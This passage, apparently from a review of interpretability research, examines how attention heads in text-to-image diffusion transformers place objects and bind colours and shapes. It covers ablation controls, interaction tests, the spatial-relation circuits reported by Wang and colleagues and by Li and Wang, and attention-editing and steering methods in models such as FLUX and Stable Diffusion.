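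An interval also helps with claims of no effect. Wu and Summa treated a change of less than 0.002 in CLIP similarity as too small to matter. Blocking the most-attended token in layer 12 changed the score by −0.0005, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0017 to 0.0007. The whole interval lies inside the margin, which supports the claim that the token isn't needed for this score. A wide interval around zero would show only that the experiment was too small.

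An experiment on Z-Image shows how much a control group of random heads can matter. Li, Yang and colleagues removed 50 heads at a time from the model, which scores 76.18 on GenEval.

| Heads removed from Z-Image | GenEval score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most concentrated on sinks | 72.94 | 3.24 |
| 50 at random, three draws | 74.02 | 2.16 |
| 50 least concentrated on sinks | 74.32 | 1.86 |

Intervening on random heads produces two thirds of the loss. A control can also match the tested heads by layer. In *I Walk the Line* (2026), a study of binding in vision transformers, every control set has the same number of heads from each layer as the set being tested.

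A layer-matched control can mislead when the tested group of heads is so large that the two overlap. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in the language model Pythia-2.8B, and its layer-matched control shared 222 heads with the group. Removing the group destroyed 97.1 percent of the ability in question, and removing the control destroyed 90.5 percent. Removing an equally large control drawn from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9 percent. The first comparison suggests that the group is hardly more important than other heads, and the second suggests that the ability depends almost entirely on the group, so researchers should report which heads the control contains.

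Testing many heads also produces false positives. With 144 heads and a 5 percent threshold, about seven would pass by chance if none mattered. To address this, researchers can correct for the number of tests, or choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. The GPT-2 study took the second approach. Five heads beat both random and layer-matched controls on the new prompts, but the evidence that they served only the task being studied was not robust.

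### What to score

CLIP similarity compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole prompt. To the extent that these vectors record only which features are present, and not which object has each feature, an image with two objects' colours swapped scores as high as the correct image. Removing a head that binds colours to shapes could then put colours on the wrong objects without lowering the score.

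Wu and Summa's results show how insensitive CLIP similarity can be. Masking the most-attended token in layer 12 changed the images by 0.347 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, compared with 0.053 for a random token, but CLIP similarity stayed stable. It also stayed stable when they masked 50 tokens, although a model trained to predict human preferences rated those images lower than images made with random masking. They limit their conclusion to such scores and note that detecting subtle errors of composition may require object detectors or human judges.

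Attention maps can't replace checking the finished image. *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) defines a binding score as the share of an attribute word's attention that falls where the object word's attention is strongest. In Stable Diffusion XL, this score explained only about 5 percent of the variance in composition failures.

Wang and colleagues detect the objects in each image and compute separate scores. The shape and colour scores require both shapes and both colours to be present. The binding score requires exactly one object for each described combination. The relation score also requires those two objects to be in the described relative position, so it can never exceed the binding score. If removing a head cuts the binding score from 0.90 to 0.45 and the relation score from 0.88 to 0.44, the relation is still right in 98 percent of the images with correct binding, so the head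 affects binding and not position.

The score also depends on what counts as a correct image. Wang and colleagues' strict rule for "above" requires the two objects' centres to be within 5 pixels of each other horizontally, while the loose rule requires only that the first object be more than 8 pixels higher. Their 36-head model with random word vectors scores 0.64 by the strict rule and 0.83 by the loose one.

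The baseline score on each task must also be high enough to fall. In the study above, GPT-2 small scores 99.5 percent on the copying task and 0.0 percent on the arithmetic task. No ablation can lower the arithmetic score, so an unchanged score there is no evidence that a head is specific to copying.

### Two heads that place objects

Li and Wang applied the method to a small PixArt-style model in *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* (listed for ICML 2026). The model has 6 layers of 6 cross-attention heads and a T5 text encoder, and they tested it on about 1,000 synthetic prompts describing objects and their relations. In heads L0H0 and L1H2, the query-key part turns a relation word into a directional pattern over the 8 by 8 grid of image tokens, and the value-output part writes that pattern into the residual stream.

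Zeroing L0H0 alone cut spatial accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35, which Li and Wang give as a loss of 48 points before rounding. Zeroing both heads cost 64 points. To find out whether the heads depend on each other, one compares the loss from removing both with the sum of the separate losses:

$$I = D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{L0H0}} - D_{\text{L1H2}} .$$

If the heads contributed independently to the score, $I$ would be zero. A positive value means that removing both does more damage than the separate removals predict. Li and Wang report $I=+0.086$, with a 95 percent interval from 0.015 to 0.157. Rearranging gives the loss from removing L1H2 alone, which is an inference from their other figures and assumes that they use this standard definition:

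$$D_{\text{L1H2}} = 0.64 - 0.48 - 0.086 \approx 0.07 .$$

| Heads zeroed | Loss of spatial accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| L0H0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| L1H2 | about 0.07 (inferred) | about 0.77 (inferred) |
| Both | 0.64 | about 0.20 (inferred) |

So removing L1H2 lowers the score by about 7 points when L0H0 is present and by 16 when it is absent. With the other two losses held fixed, the ends of the interval would put the 7-point drop between almost nothing and about 15 points. A test that removed one head at a time could easily have missed L1H2.

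The interaction may mean that L1H2 partly stands in for L0H0, but it could also arise simply because accuracy is a yes-or-no score. If L0H0 normally pushes the object far enough to pass the test, losing a small extra push from L1H2 changes few outcomes. Without L0H0, more images lie near the borderline, and the same small push determines whether they pass. Measuring the distance between the two objects in pixels would help distinguish these explanations. If L1H2 gives the same push with or without L0H0, it should shift the objects by about the same amount in both cases.

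A search combining four methods found no other partner for placing objects among the heads tested, with interactions of at most 1.3 points in either direction. This is good evidence against a second such pair, but weaker evidence against a job spread over three or more heads. Testing every triple would also take many more tests, since 36 heads form 7,140 triples but only 630 pairs. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes 75 percent of the heads at once instead of testing every combination, to reduce the influence of such interactions on the estimate for each head.

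Removing layer 2 alone had almost no effect, but removing it together with layer 0 damaged colour and shape far more than the separate removals predicted. Li and Wang conclude that a second stage, which binds the objects, is spread over layer 2, and that scoring pairs only on spatial accuracy would not have revealed it. Removing layer 0 together with some other layer would be a useful control, because a model that has already lost a whole layer may be fragile in general.

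The result is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that their T5 models barely use the relation word and take the relation from the shape words. Zeroing all of L0H0 can't show which word the head uses, but blocking only "above" in that head, and then only the second shape word, would.

Li and Wang also tracked the circuit during training. The magnitude of its projection rose rapidly between epochs 750 and 1000, and accuracy rose about 200 epochs later. One would expect this order if the model needs the circuit to place objects, although other parts of the model may have been changing at the same time. Removing the two heads from copies of the model saved during training would test this directly.

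### A checklist for claims about a head

1. Does the intervention act before the output matrix, and do the original images come back exactly when it is switched off?
2. Does the change match the claim? To show that a head uses the word "above", researchers need to change $B$ or $V'$ for that word, because $m=0$ removes every word.
3. Did they replace the output with zero or a mean, and which prompts went into the mean?
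4. Which denoising steps and guidance passes did they change?
5. Did both runs start from the same noise, and did the test use different prompts from those that picked out the head?
6. How much damage do equally many random heads from the same layers do?
7. Do shape, colour, binding and position have separate scores, each with room to fall?
8. Does the interval for the difference exclude zero? If the claim is that a head doesn't matter, does the whole interval lie within a margin set in advance?
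9. If removing the head has no effect, did the researchers also remove it together with heads that could replace it?
10. Does transplanting the head's output from another prompt change the picture in the predicted way?

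## A full worked case: placing two objects according to a relation word

Wang and colleagues applied the full method to the small task of placing two coloured shapes. They searched for the heads that place the shapes, worked out what those heads compute, and then disabled them. They repeated this with different text encoders and found that the word supplying the relation depended on the encoder. Given the prompt "red square is above blue circle", a model with random word vectors takes the relation from the word "above", whereas a model with T5 vectors takes it mostly from the word "circle".

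### The training images

Each image is 128 by 128 pixels and shows two different shapes, chosen from circle, square and triangle, on a grey background. One shape is red and the other blue, and each is about 32 pixels across. A program places their centres at random and writes a caption describing their relative position. If the centres are within 5 pixels of each other horizontally, the relation is "above" or "below". If they are within 5 pixels vertically, it is "left of" or "right of". Every other arrangement gets one of four diagonal relations, such as "to the upper left of". Each relation has two or three phrasings, and the program omits each colour word from half the captions. The dataset has 10,000 images.

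The random placement makes the set unbalanced. Two centres seldom line up within 5 pixels, so each of the four straight relations has only about 240 images, while each diagonal one has about 1,600. In the remaining images, about a quarter of the set, the shapes overlap and the captions use "in front of" or "behind". The tests leave out those two relations.

In the training procedure as Wang and colleagues describe it, the shape named first is always red and the shape named second is always blue. Yet half of their 96 test prompts have the colours the other way round, as in "blue triangle is to the upper left of red square". If they built the training set exactly as described, that colour order never appeared in training, and a model could colour every training image correctly from word order alone. This matters for findings about colour words but not for the findings about relations.

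### One architecture, four ways of encoding the text

The models follow PixArt's design and come in four sizes, from 3 layers of 3 heads to 12 layers of 12.

Wang and colleagues compared four text encoders: T5-XXL, the larger of the two CLIP encoders in Stable Diffusion XL, and two versions of a random encoder. The random encoder gives each word piece a fixed vector of 4,096 random numbers, scaled to about the length of a T5 vector (7.5). Random vectors with this many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so "above" is no closer to "below" than it is to "red", and the diffusion transformer has to learn from the images what each word does. One version also adds a code for the word's position in the prompt, made of sines and cosines and multiplied by 1/6. The code's length is $\sqrt{2048}/6\approx 7.5$, so the word's identity and position count about equally in the vector.

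A model loses the word order and fails on relations if it lacks the place code. Adding the code lets it get the relation right about as often as a T5 model does, so learning these relations doesn't require a pretrained language model.

All the successful models learned colour first, then shape, then which colour goes with which shape, and finally the spatial relation. With T5, the models learned faster and the stages were closer together. One explanation is that a T5 vector for "square" already contains some information about its colour and its neighbours, which leaves less for the diffusion transformer to work out.

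### How accurate the models are

In Wang and colleagues' table of results, the largest random-vector model scores 0.843 on the relation and the largest T5 model 0.808, over 264 prompts with 50 images each. Both scores use a loose rule that accepts "above and to the right" as a case of "above". Even so, they are lower than the near-perfect accuracy that Wang and colleagues describe in their abstract.

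Most of the shortfall comes from incorrect binding. The relation score requires correct binding, which only 85.5 percent of the random-vector model's images and 82.0 percent of the T5 model's images have. Among those images, the relation is right in 98.6 and 98.5 percent, respectively, so "near-perfect" fairly describes the placement but not the images as a whole. Some of the failures may also come from the detector, which accepts a shape as red only if its average red value is within 25 of the maximum and its green and blue values are near zero.

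Under the strict rule, the scores fall to 0.758 and 0.749. The loss comes entirely from "above", "below", "left of" and "right of", because the strict rule is more lenient for diagonal relations. It requires an offset of more than 5 pixels in each direction, while the loose rule requires more than 8. If the diagonal scores do not fall and the eight relations have equal numbers of prompts, the four straight relations must lose at least 17 points on average in the random-vector model. The straight relations also have the fewest training images.

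One T5 model in the table, of the largest size and labelled as trained with weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), failed to learn the task. It scores 0.033 on the relation and rarely draws the right shapes. The six-layer T5 model with the same label scores 0.854. The findings below come from models that learned the task, and the table doesn't show how often training fails.

### A head that marks the place

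Wang and colleagues call L2H8, the head that stood out in the synopsis of the random-vector model, a spatial relation head. It connects the first-named object's patches with the relation words. A handful of heads share this role for the other object's patches.

L2H8 is active from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise. For "above", patches at the top of the canvas attend to the relation word more than patches at the bottom. Over the following steps the attention narrows to the spot where the object is taking shape.

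Since nothing is visible at the first step, the pattern has to come from the position vectors the model adds to its image tokens. Wang and colleagues confirmed this from the weights. The head's map for a relation word, calculated as in the screen, increases smoothly across the canvas in the direction the word names. For "below and to the right of", the map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". Patches at the lower right score high for both words, those at the lower left and upper right for only one, and those at the upper left for neither.

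A ramp is also what we would expect from the training data. When the square is above the circle, the circle has to fit below the square, and the room for it shrinks linearly as the square moves down. The number of training images with the square at each height therefore falls linearly from the top until no room is left. A model that has to predict the square's position from noise should spread its predictions across heights in roughly those proportions.

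The value-output part then writes a vector into the patches in proportion to their attention. Wang and colleagues describe this vector as a positional tag, which marks where the first-named object should go. The name implies that L2H8 writes nearly the same vector for "left" as for "above", and that the query-key part determines where the vector is written. A later head can use the tag in the same way for every relation only if the vectors are this similar, which one could check from the weights. If the vectors for different relation words pointed in different directions, the tag would also carry information about which relation the prompt named.

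### A head that fetches the shape

In L4H3, two layers later, each object's patches attend to that object's shape word. In the example prompt, patches where the square is forming attend to "square" and patches where the circle is forming attend to "circle". This holds regardless of the order of the shapes in the prompt or the relation between them. Wang and colleagues call L4H3 an object generation head because its value-output part turns the shape word into visual content.

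L4H3 works later than L2H8, mainly in steps 4 to 8 of the 14. For one prompt that Wang and colleagues followed, the two objects became clearly visible at their final positions in the model's running estimate of the finished image between steps 4 and 6. This timing fits a sequence in which L2H8 marks out regions of the canvas and L4H3 then fills in the shapes. By itself it is weak evidence, since two heads can be active one after the other without the later one depending on the earlier one.

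To test the dependence, they added the vector that L2H8 writes for a relation to the position vectors of the image tokens that L4H3 receives. Tagged patches then attended selectively to "square". Without the added vector, L4H3 showed no clear pattern.

In the random-vector model, the vector for "square" differs between "square above circle" and "circle above square" only in the code for its position in the prompt. L4H3's keys must therefore use that code if a tag that means "the first-named object goes here" is to select "square" in the first prompt and "circle" in the second. Without the code, the tags could still mark a place in the image but could not select the shape that belongs there, which explains why the model without the code fails as it does.

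The test shows that the two heads' matrices fit together. It shows less about how much L4H3 depends on L2H8 in a real run, because the calculation skips everything the layers in between add to the image tokens. A more direct test would generate images normally but remove L2H8's output from L4H3's queries only. If the shapes then land in the wrong places, the tag affects placement through those queries. If they still land correctly, L4H3 must get its directions from elsewhere.

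### What the ablations removed

Wang and colleagues then removed what each head takes from a chosen group of words, one head at a time.

| Head | Words whose contribution they removed | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2H8 | relation words | relation | 67% | 33% |
| L4H3 | object words | shape | 90% | 76% |

No other head had more than a small effect on either score. They conclude that the circuit is highly concentrated. The evidence supports this much better for the relation than for the shape.

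A score of 33 percent is about what chance gives. By the loose rule, a model that drew both objects correctly but placed them at random would satisfy "above" a little over 40 percent of the time and "to the upper right of" less than 20 percent of the time, which averages to about 30 percent over the eight relations. Without L2H8's contribution from the relation words, the model seems to place the objects almost independently of the requested relation.

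The baseline complicates this reading. The unmodified model scores 67 percent in this experiment but 84 percent in the main table, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. According to the appendix, the main text's relation scores use the loose rule. If this experiment used the strict rule instead, chance would be about 12 percent, and a score of 33 percent would mean that a good deal of relation information still gets through. The head matters a great deal under either rule, but whether it is the only route for relation information depends on which rule the experiment used.

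Without L4H3's contribution, the shape score is still 76 percent, far above the one third expected from guessing among the three possible pairs of different shapes. Most of the shape information must therefore reach the image through other heads. Removing one head at a time won't reveal them if the remaining heads make up for the missing one. L4H3 is best described as the clearest of several heads that bring shape information into the image.

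Wang and colleagues also examined other sizes of the random-vector model. Spatial relation heads appeared in the largest model and in the models with 6 layers, but not in the 3-layer model, which scored about 5 percent on the relation. This doesn't show that the head is necessary, because the 3-layer model had not learned the task well enough for a missing relation head to be informative. It drew the right pair of shapes in only 27 to 37 percent of images, which is about chance.

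### T5: the relation is in the noun

The synopsis of the T5 model had no clear pattern for relation words, so Wang and colleagues asked whether the image tokens got the relation from other words. They blocked attention to one group of text tokens at a time.

| Tokens blocked | Effect on the T5 model |
|---|---|
| Relation words | little |
| Filler words | little |
| Colour words | little |
| First shape word | relation score falls by 15% |
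| Second shape word | shape, binding and relation scores all fall by 50% |
| End-of-text marker | all scores collapse |

Blocking "above" hardly changes where the objects go, so the model doesn't need that token. The colour words also have little effect, which suggests that colour, too, reaches the image through the shape words. However, a training set in which word order predicts colour would produce the same result.

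The large effect of blocking the second shape word is hard to interpret. Blocking "circle" in the example prompt removes the circle, and the relation score requires both objects, so it falls even if "circle" contains nothing about "above". The collapse after blocking the end marker is also ambiguous, because the block may have moved the marker's share of attention to other words in every head at once.

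Wang and colleagues settle the matter by analyzing the vectors themselves and then making an edit. They split the vector of the second shape word into four parts. For each part, the table gives the share of the variance that only that part can explain, before and after the model's MLP.

| Part | T5 vector | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Its own shape | 37.5% | 14.9% |
| Its own colour | 4.7% | 8.0% |
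| The other object's shape | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| The relation | 12.1% | 21.3% |

So the vector for "circle" contains a good deal of information about "above", and the MLP, which is trained as part of the diffusion model, turns the relation from a minor part of the vector into the largest. Shuffling the relation labels among the prompts checks that the relation's share isn't an accident of fitting many numbers. In the example that Wang and colleagues tabulate for the T5 vectors, the p-value is 0.0099, or 1/101, which would fit a test with 100 shuffles in which none did as well as the real labels.

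That the information is present doesn't mean that the model uses it. Wang and colleagues therefore edited the vector. In the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they changed the vector $e$ of "square" to

$$e' = e - b_{\text{lower left}} + 2\,b_{\text{lower right}},$$

where each $b$ is the relation part that they had estimated. The objects moved to the new arrangement, while their shapes and colours stayed largely the same. The words of the prompt, including "lower left", had not changed. This is much better evidence than the masking, because both objects are still in the picture and only their positions differ.

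The edit provides limited evidence about heads for two reasons. It adds the new relation at twice its natural strength, so the edited vector lies somewhat outside anything that T5 would produce. The edited vector also reaches every cross-attention head through both keys and values, so the edit shows which token matters but not which head uses it.

Wang and colleagues then went back to the weights and ran the relation parts, taken after the MLP, through the screen for ramp-shaped maps. L3H7 stood out, with an alignment of −0.98. "Above" describes where the square is relative to the circle, and the token for "circle" carries this information. A head that places the circle should attend to that token most at the bottom of the canvas, the reverse of the ramp for "above", which would explain the negative sign. L3H7 could then choose the circle's position and retrieve information about the object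 in a single operation, because the token carries both.

On their project page, Wang and colleagues draw the T5 circuit with aligned and anti-aligned relation heads, followed by an object head that reads a tag. In this diagram, the layout is much the same as the random-vector circuit's, but the relation comes from a different token.

### One extra "the"

The T5 and random-vector models respond very differently to a trivial change of wording. Every training caption has the form "square is above circle", with or without colours. Wang and colleagues tested other templates, including one with "the" before the second object. Offsets in the table are average positions of the first object relative to the second, in pixels, with negative numbers meaning left and up. The offsets should average to zero over all eight relations.

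| Model and prompt | Binding | Relation, loose | Relation, strict | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, training wording | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.758 | −0.4, −0.9 |
| Random vectors, "square is above the circle" | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.717 | −0.3, −0.4 |
| Random vectors, "the square is above the circle" | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.614 | −0.9, 0.5 |
| T5, training wording | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.749 | −0.8, −0.5 |
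| T5, "square is above the circle" | 0.894 | 0.498 | 0.306 | −33.7, −24.9 |
| T5, "square above the circle" | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.217 | −35.1, −37.0 |

Adding one word lowers the T5 model's relation score by 31 points. Its binding score rises, so the model still draws the right objects but in the wrong places. The six-layer T5 models drop by about as much, from 0.810 to 0.487 and from 0.854 to 0.521, so the drop is probably not an accident of one training run.

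Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra word shifts the vectors away from the directions the model learned to use. The offsets point to a more specific failure, in which the first object ends up well to the upper left of the second, whatever the prompt asks for. If the model had merely lost the relation, it would scatter the objects evenly, and the average offset would stay near zero. On prompts like "square above the circle", a model that always put the first object to the upper left would be right by the loose rule for "above", "left of" and "to the upper left of", and wrong for the other five relations. With a binding score of 0.925, it would score 3/8 × 0.925 ≈ 0.35, not far below the actual 0.400.

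Adding "the" seems to change the vector of "circle" in a way that makes the heads respond as they would to "upper left". One could test this without generating an image by subtracting the vector of "circle" without "the" from the vector with it and checking whether the difference aligns with the relation part for "upper left".

In the random-vector model, an extra "the" can only shift later words by one place. The training captions already include such shifts, since the second shape comes anywhere from the fourth word to the eleventh, depending on the phrasing and the colour words. The model's score doesn't drop under the loose rule, but it loses 14 points under the strict rule when both objects get a "the", so its placement becomes less exact even though the direction remains right.

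Wang and colleagues suggest, based on the T5 result, that the text encoder may be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real systems, and that improving it may matter more than improving the diffusion transformer. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the fragility may come from combining a contextual encoder with very uniform captions. Their models saw only one sentence pattern in training, and a T5 model trained on captions with and without "the" could have learned both versions of the vector.

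### CLIP and a pretrained model

The CLIP model has two relation heads of opposite sign. If the sign means what it seems to mean in L3H7, one head steers the first-named object and the other steers the second. CLIP also mixes context into its tokens, but unlike the T5 model, the CLIP model kept its accuracy when Wang and colleagues added filler words to the prompt. Context mixing alone therefore can't explain the T5 model's collapse.

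T5 lets every token draw on the whole prompt, while CLIP's text encoder lets a token draw only on the tokens before it. This difference may be relevant. In a CLIP model, the vector for "square" in "square is above circle" can't carry information about "above", so the relation has to come from the relation words, "circle" or the end marker. Blocking these in turn, as Wang and colleagues did for T5, would show which of them the model uses.

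They also tried the screen on PixArt-Σ, a pretrained successor of PixArt-α that generates ordinary scenes. Only 8 of the 30 object pairs they tried were usable for studying spatial relations. The screen produced three candidate heads.

This is some evidence that ramp-shaped heads exist outside the toy task, but a high score on the screen is much weaker than the evidence for L2H8. The 8 usable pairs are also a selected sample. If the model already handles these pairs well, studying them may explain its successes but not the failures that prompted the work, which are mostly in the other 22 pairs.

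### How far Li and Wang's account conflicts

According to Li and Wang, L0H0 and L1H2 in their small T5 model turn "each relation token" into a directional pattern. Taken literally, this means the T5 model uses the same circuit as the random-vector model. Wang and colleagues, however, found that their T5 models hardly need the relation words. The papers share an author, Binxu Wang, so a difference in basic outlook is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

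The two accounts may differ partly in terminology. For contextual encoders, Wang and colleagues' screen uses the relation part of the shape words' vectors instead of the vector for "above". If Li and Wang obtained their relation vectors in the same way, then by "relation token" they mean the direction that represents "above", wherever in the prompt it occurs, and the two accounts agree.

If they do mean the token of the word itself, the claims can't both be true of the same model. If L0H0 takes the relation from "above", blocking attention to "above" should lower the score by a large part of the 48 points that Li and Wang's model loses without that head. But in Wang and colleagues' T5 experiment, blocking it had little effect.

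Both could still be true of different models. L3H7 can't exist in a model with six heads per layer, so at least that finding comes from a larger model than Li and Wang's. A diffusion transformer that uses T5 could still read the relation word, whose vector presumably contains the relation at least as clearly as a neighbouring noun's vector does. Which token a model relies on may depend on its size or its random initialization. Training several models of each size and blocking the relation words in each would show whether models with T5 always take the T5 route or whether it is one of two common solutions.

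The accounts agree better on the next stage. Li and Wang's object-binding stage is spread over a whole layer, and the random-vector model keeps most of its shape score when L4H3 is removed. In both cases, a few early heads handle the layout, and the work of filling in the objects is shared more widely.

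## How large pretrained models bind and retrieve attributes

Wang and colleagues trained their small models on one kind of picture, and a few heads account for much of how those models place the two shapes. Released models can draw almost anything, and the evidence on how they assign a colour to the right object is more scattered. Some of it comes from image-editing methods of 2022 to 2024, which changed only one of the two parts of cross-attention. The rest comes from 2026 studies that measured attributes by layer, head or feature.

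### Editing methods as tests of half a head

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, wanted to change a word in a prompt without getting an entirely different picture. They used Imagen, a Google model with a U-Net and a frozen T5 encoder. Their method generates images from the old and new prompts in parallel, starting from the same noise. At each step it copies the attention weights from the old prompt's run into the new one, head by head, while the values still come from the new prompt. When they changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, copying the weights preserved the composition, whereas reusing only the starting noise changed it completely.

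Across all heads together, the query-key part determines much of the layout and the value-output part supplies the content, but the division isn't strict. Changing "a big red bicycle" to "a big red car" while copying the attention weights at every step still produced a bicycle. The patches received the values of "car", but the copied weights arranged them as a bicycle, and that arrangement determined which object appeared. Copying the weights only during the early steps lets the car take its own shape. This suggests that correct values can't fix binding when the attention pattern is wrong, but it doesn't establish how often real binding errors arise that way.

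*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* kept the pattern and changed the values. Its target was CLIP, in which each token's vector draws on the tokens before it. In "a yellow apple and red bananas", the vector for "bananas" contains some of "yellow", and Stable Diffusion tends to draw yellow bananas. (The example is awkward, since most bananas are yellow anyway.) A parser finds the noun phrases, CLIP encodes each one separately, and the method puts the clean vectors back into the full prompt, one phrase at a time. With $k$ phrases, the layer computes

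$$\frac{1}{k+1}\,A\,(V_{\text{full}}+V_1+\dots+V_k),$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights from the full prompt's keys, and $V_i$ holds the full prompt's values with only phrase $i$ replaced.

The gain was small. When annotators checked images from prompts of the form "a red apple and a yellow banana", they found both objects in the right colours in 19.2 percent of Stable Diffusion's images and 22.7 percent of the modified model's. Part of this gain came from drawing both objects more often (38.0 percent of images, up from 34.5). Among images that contained both, the colours were right in about 60 percent, up from 56. On longer natural captions, annotators preferred the modified model's image in 42.2 percent of comparisons and the original's in 35.6 percent, but they gave better-matched colours as the reason in only 14.1 percent of the modified model's wins.

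This is weak evidence against the idea that mixed text vectors cause the errors, because the method cleans them only partly. For a prompt with two separate noun phrases, the vector for "bananas" is clean in one of the three value tables and mixed in the other two, so two thirds of what the heads write for it is unchanged. The method also leaves the padding vectors unchanged. When the researchers dropped the words and kept only the nearest padding vector, image quality was poor but the general layout and content survived, so the padding vectors contain a summary of the whole prompt, including its colours.

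The same researchers argue that inaccurate attention contributes little to colour errors. In their example, an image of a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles, the attention map for "yellow" slightly covered the tiles, but no yellow appeared on them. One image with a faint overlap isn't enough to support that conclusion, and the next experiment is evidence against it.

*Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) constrains the attention pattern with focused cross-attention, which generates each image twice. From the first run, it takes the average attention map of each object word and marks the region where that map exceeds a threshold. In the second run, it adds minus infinity to the scores of the object's attributes outside that region, so that no patch of the banana can attend to the apple's "yellow". The first run can stop after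 a tenth of the steps with almost no loss, which fits Hertz and colleagues' finding that the layout forms early.

They tested this mask alone in DeepFloyd IF, an open model built like Imagen. The share of images with both objects in the right colours rose from 35.6 to 43.1 percent, and the share in which an object had at least some of the other's colour fell from 73.0 to 60.6 percent. (Their text gives the second drop as 2.5 points, but the figures in their table differ by 12.4.) So attention to the wrong region causes a good part of the leakage, but most images still leak. The mask blocks only colour that comes directly from the colour word, and colour can also come from an object word whose vector has picked it up, from the padding, or from neighbouring patches through self-attention.

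In Stable Diffusion, Trusca and colleagues combined the mask with separately encoded phrases. They trained a classifier to judge whether an image fits its prompt better than the same prompt with the two attributes swapped, a test on which guessing scores 50 percent. The unmodified model scored 59.1 percent, the mask alone 60.4, the separate phrases alone 61.4, and both together 63.5. The gains are small and roughly additive, as they would be if some errors arose in the values and others in the attention pattern.

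### Which layers write an attribute

In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes in the gender and race of the people a model depicts when the prompt names only an occupation. Joint-attention models have no separate cross-attention to edit, so the team first searched for the layers that matter. They wrote pairs of prompts with the same occupation but a different gender or race, and ran each pair from the same noise. They then copied one layer's output for the image tokens from the first run into the second, only during the early steps, and measured how close the second run's image came to the first's.

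The effect was concentrated in a few layers. In FLUX.1-dev it peaked at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, and in Stable Diffusion 3 the highest scores were at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. To find out which of these take the attribute from the text, Chen and colleagues used prompts that name the attribute and computed a write-in score for each image token $i$ and the attribute word $k$:

$$E_i=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_h\big(A^{(h)}_{ik}\,\|V^{(h)}_k\|\big)^2}.$$

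This score multiplies how much a patch attends to the word by the length of the word's value vector, then pools the results across heads. It was highest at layer 18 of FLUX.1-dev and layer 3 of Stable Diffusion 3. Both layers also stood out in the copying experiment, which doesn't use attention weights, so the agreement is some evidence for the result.

However, the score leaves out the output matrix and any timestep scaling, and it pools the heads, so it can't be used to identify which head in layer 18 does the writing. Layer 18, counted from zero, is also the last of FLUX.1's 19 double-stream layers, so the peak there may partly reflect the change to single-stream layers.

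Chen and colleagues then learned a vector for each selected layer and added it to the image tokens to steer the model towards a gender or race. They scored the balance of the generated groups from 0 (only one group appears) to 1 (all groups appear equally often). In Stable Diffusion 3, steering raised the score from 0.113 to 0.597 for gender and from 0.176 to 0.656 for race. Steering at randomly chosen layers achieved about two thirds of these gains, reaching 0.430 and 0.506, so the selected layers are better places to intervene but far from the only ones. Adding the difference between the two runs' internal states, without any training, had almost no effect.

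The experiments also found a feedback loop between text and image tokens. In Stable Diffusion 3, the text tokens of a neutral prompt soon became more similar to those of the stereotyped prompt than to those of its opposite. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the half-formed image, which the text tokens can attend to. The similarity alone could also come from associations in the text encoder, but there is better evidence for their explanation: steering only the image tokens moved the text tokens towards those of the opposite prompt.

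These results concern retrieval much more than binding, because the basic prompts describe one person and there is no second object the attribute could be bound to. Colour may enter at different layers than gender does.

### Heads whose keys predict a missing object

A model can't colour an object it doesn't draw, and missing objects are among the most common failures. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* examines this failure in each attention head of FLUX.1-dev. The paper generates images from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and labels each object as present or missing with two automatic detectors, keeping only the cases where they agree. For each of the 1,368 heads, it trains a linear probe to predict the label from the key vector of the object's word.

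The probes were trained only on the middle steps, where the final label matched what the model had drawn so far in 97 percent of cases. At early steps nothing is visible yet, so the label matched in only 41 percent. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked at 91.0 percent in a middle-layer head. The 300 best heads all exceeded 80 percent. Since the word is the same whether or not the object appears, information about the object's presence has to come from the image tokens through joint attention.

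To correct omissions, the researchers subtracted each head's average key for present objects from its average key for missing ones. They added a multiple of the difference to the word's key in the 300 best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. This makes the key look as if the object were still missing. The table gives the share of images that contained every requested object.

| Change to FLUX.1-dev | Two objects | Four objects | Six objects |
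|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Learned direction, 300 best heads | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Learned direction, 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Learned direction, all heads | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Random direction, 300 best heads | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Opposite direction, 300 best heads | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Changing the keys in the opposite direction makes the failures much worse, and changing them in random heads barely helps with two or six objects, so both the direction and the choice of heads matter. But for six objects, a random direction in the right heads produces more than half the gain, so some of the benefit in crowded prompts seems to come from changing these keys in almost any way.

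A more specific test used 100 images in which FLUX had left out an object. Changing the key of the missing object's word brought the object back in 70 of them, while changing the keys of objects already present did so in 14. This is the clearest evidence that attention limits the drawing of objects. Changing the key doesn't change the word's value in that layer, so the word's content was already available, but too little of it reached the image.

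Colours improved much less. On the colour prompts of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of compositional prompts, applying the change to both object and attribute words raised FLUX's score from 0.792 to 0.801. Shape improved from 0.500 to 0.582 and texture from 0.642 to 0.704. The researchers had trained the probes only on objects because they found it hard to label a missing attribute separately from its object. A probe that detects a colour on the wrong object would test binding more directly, but it would need labels for where each colour appears. As a side effect, the method sometimes draws more copies of an object than the prompt asks for.

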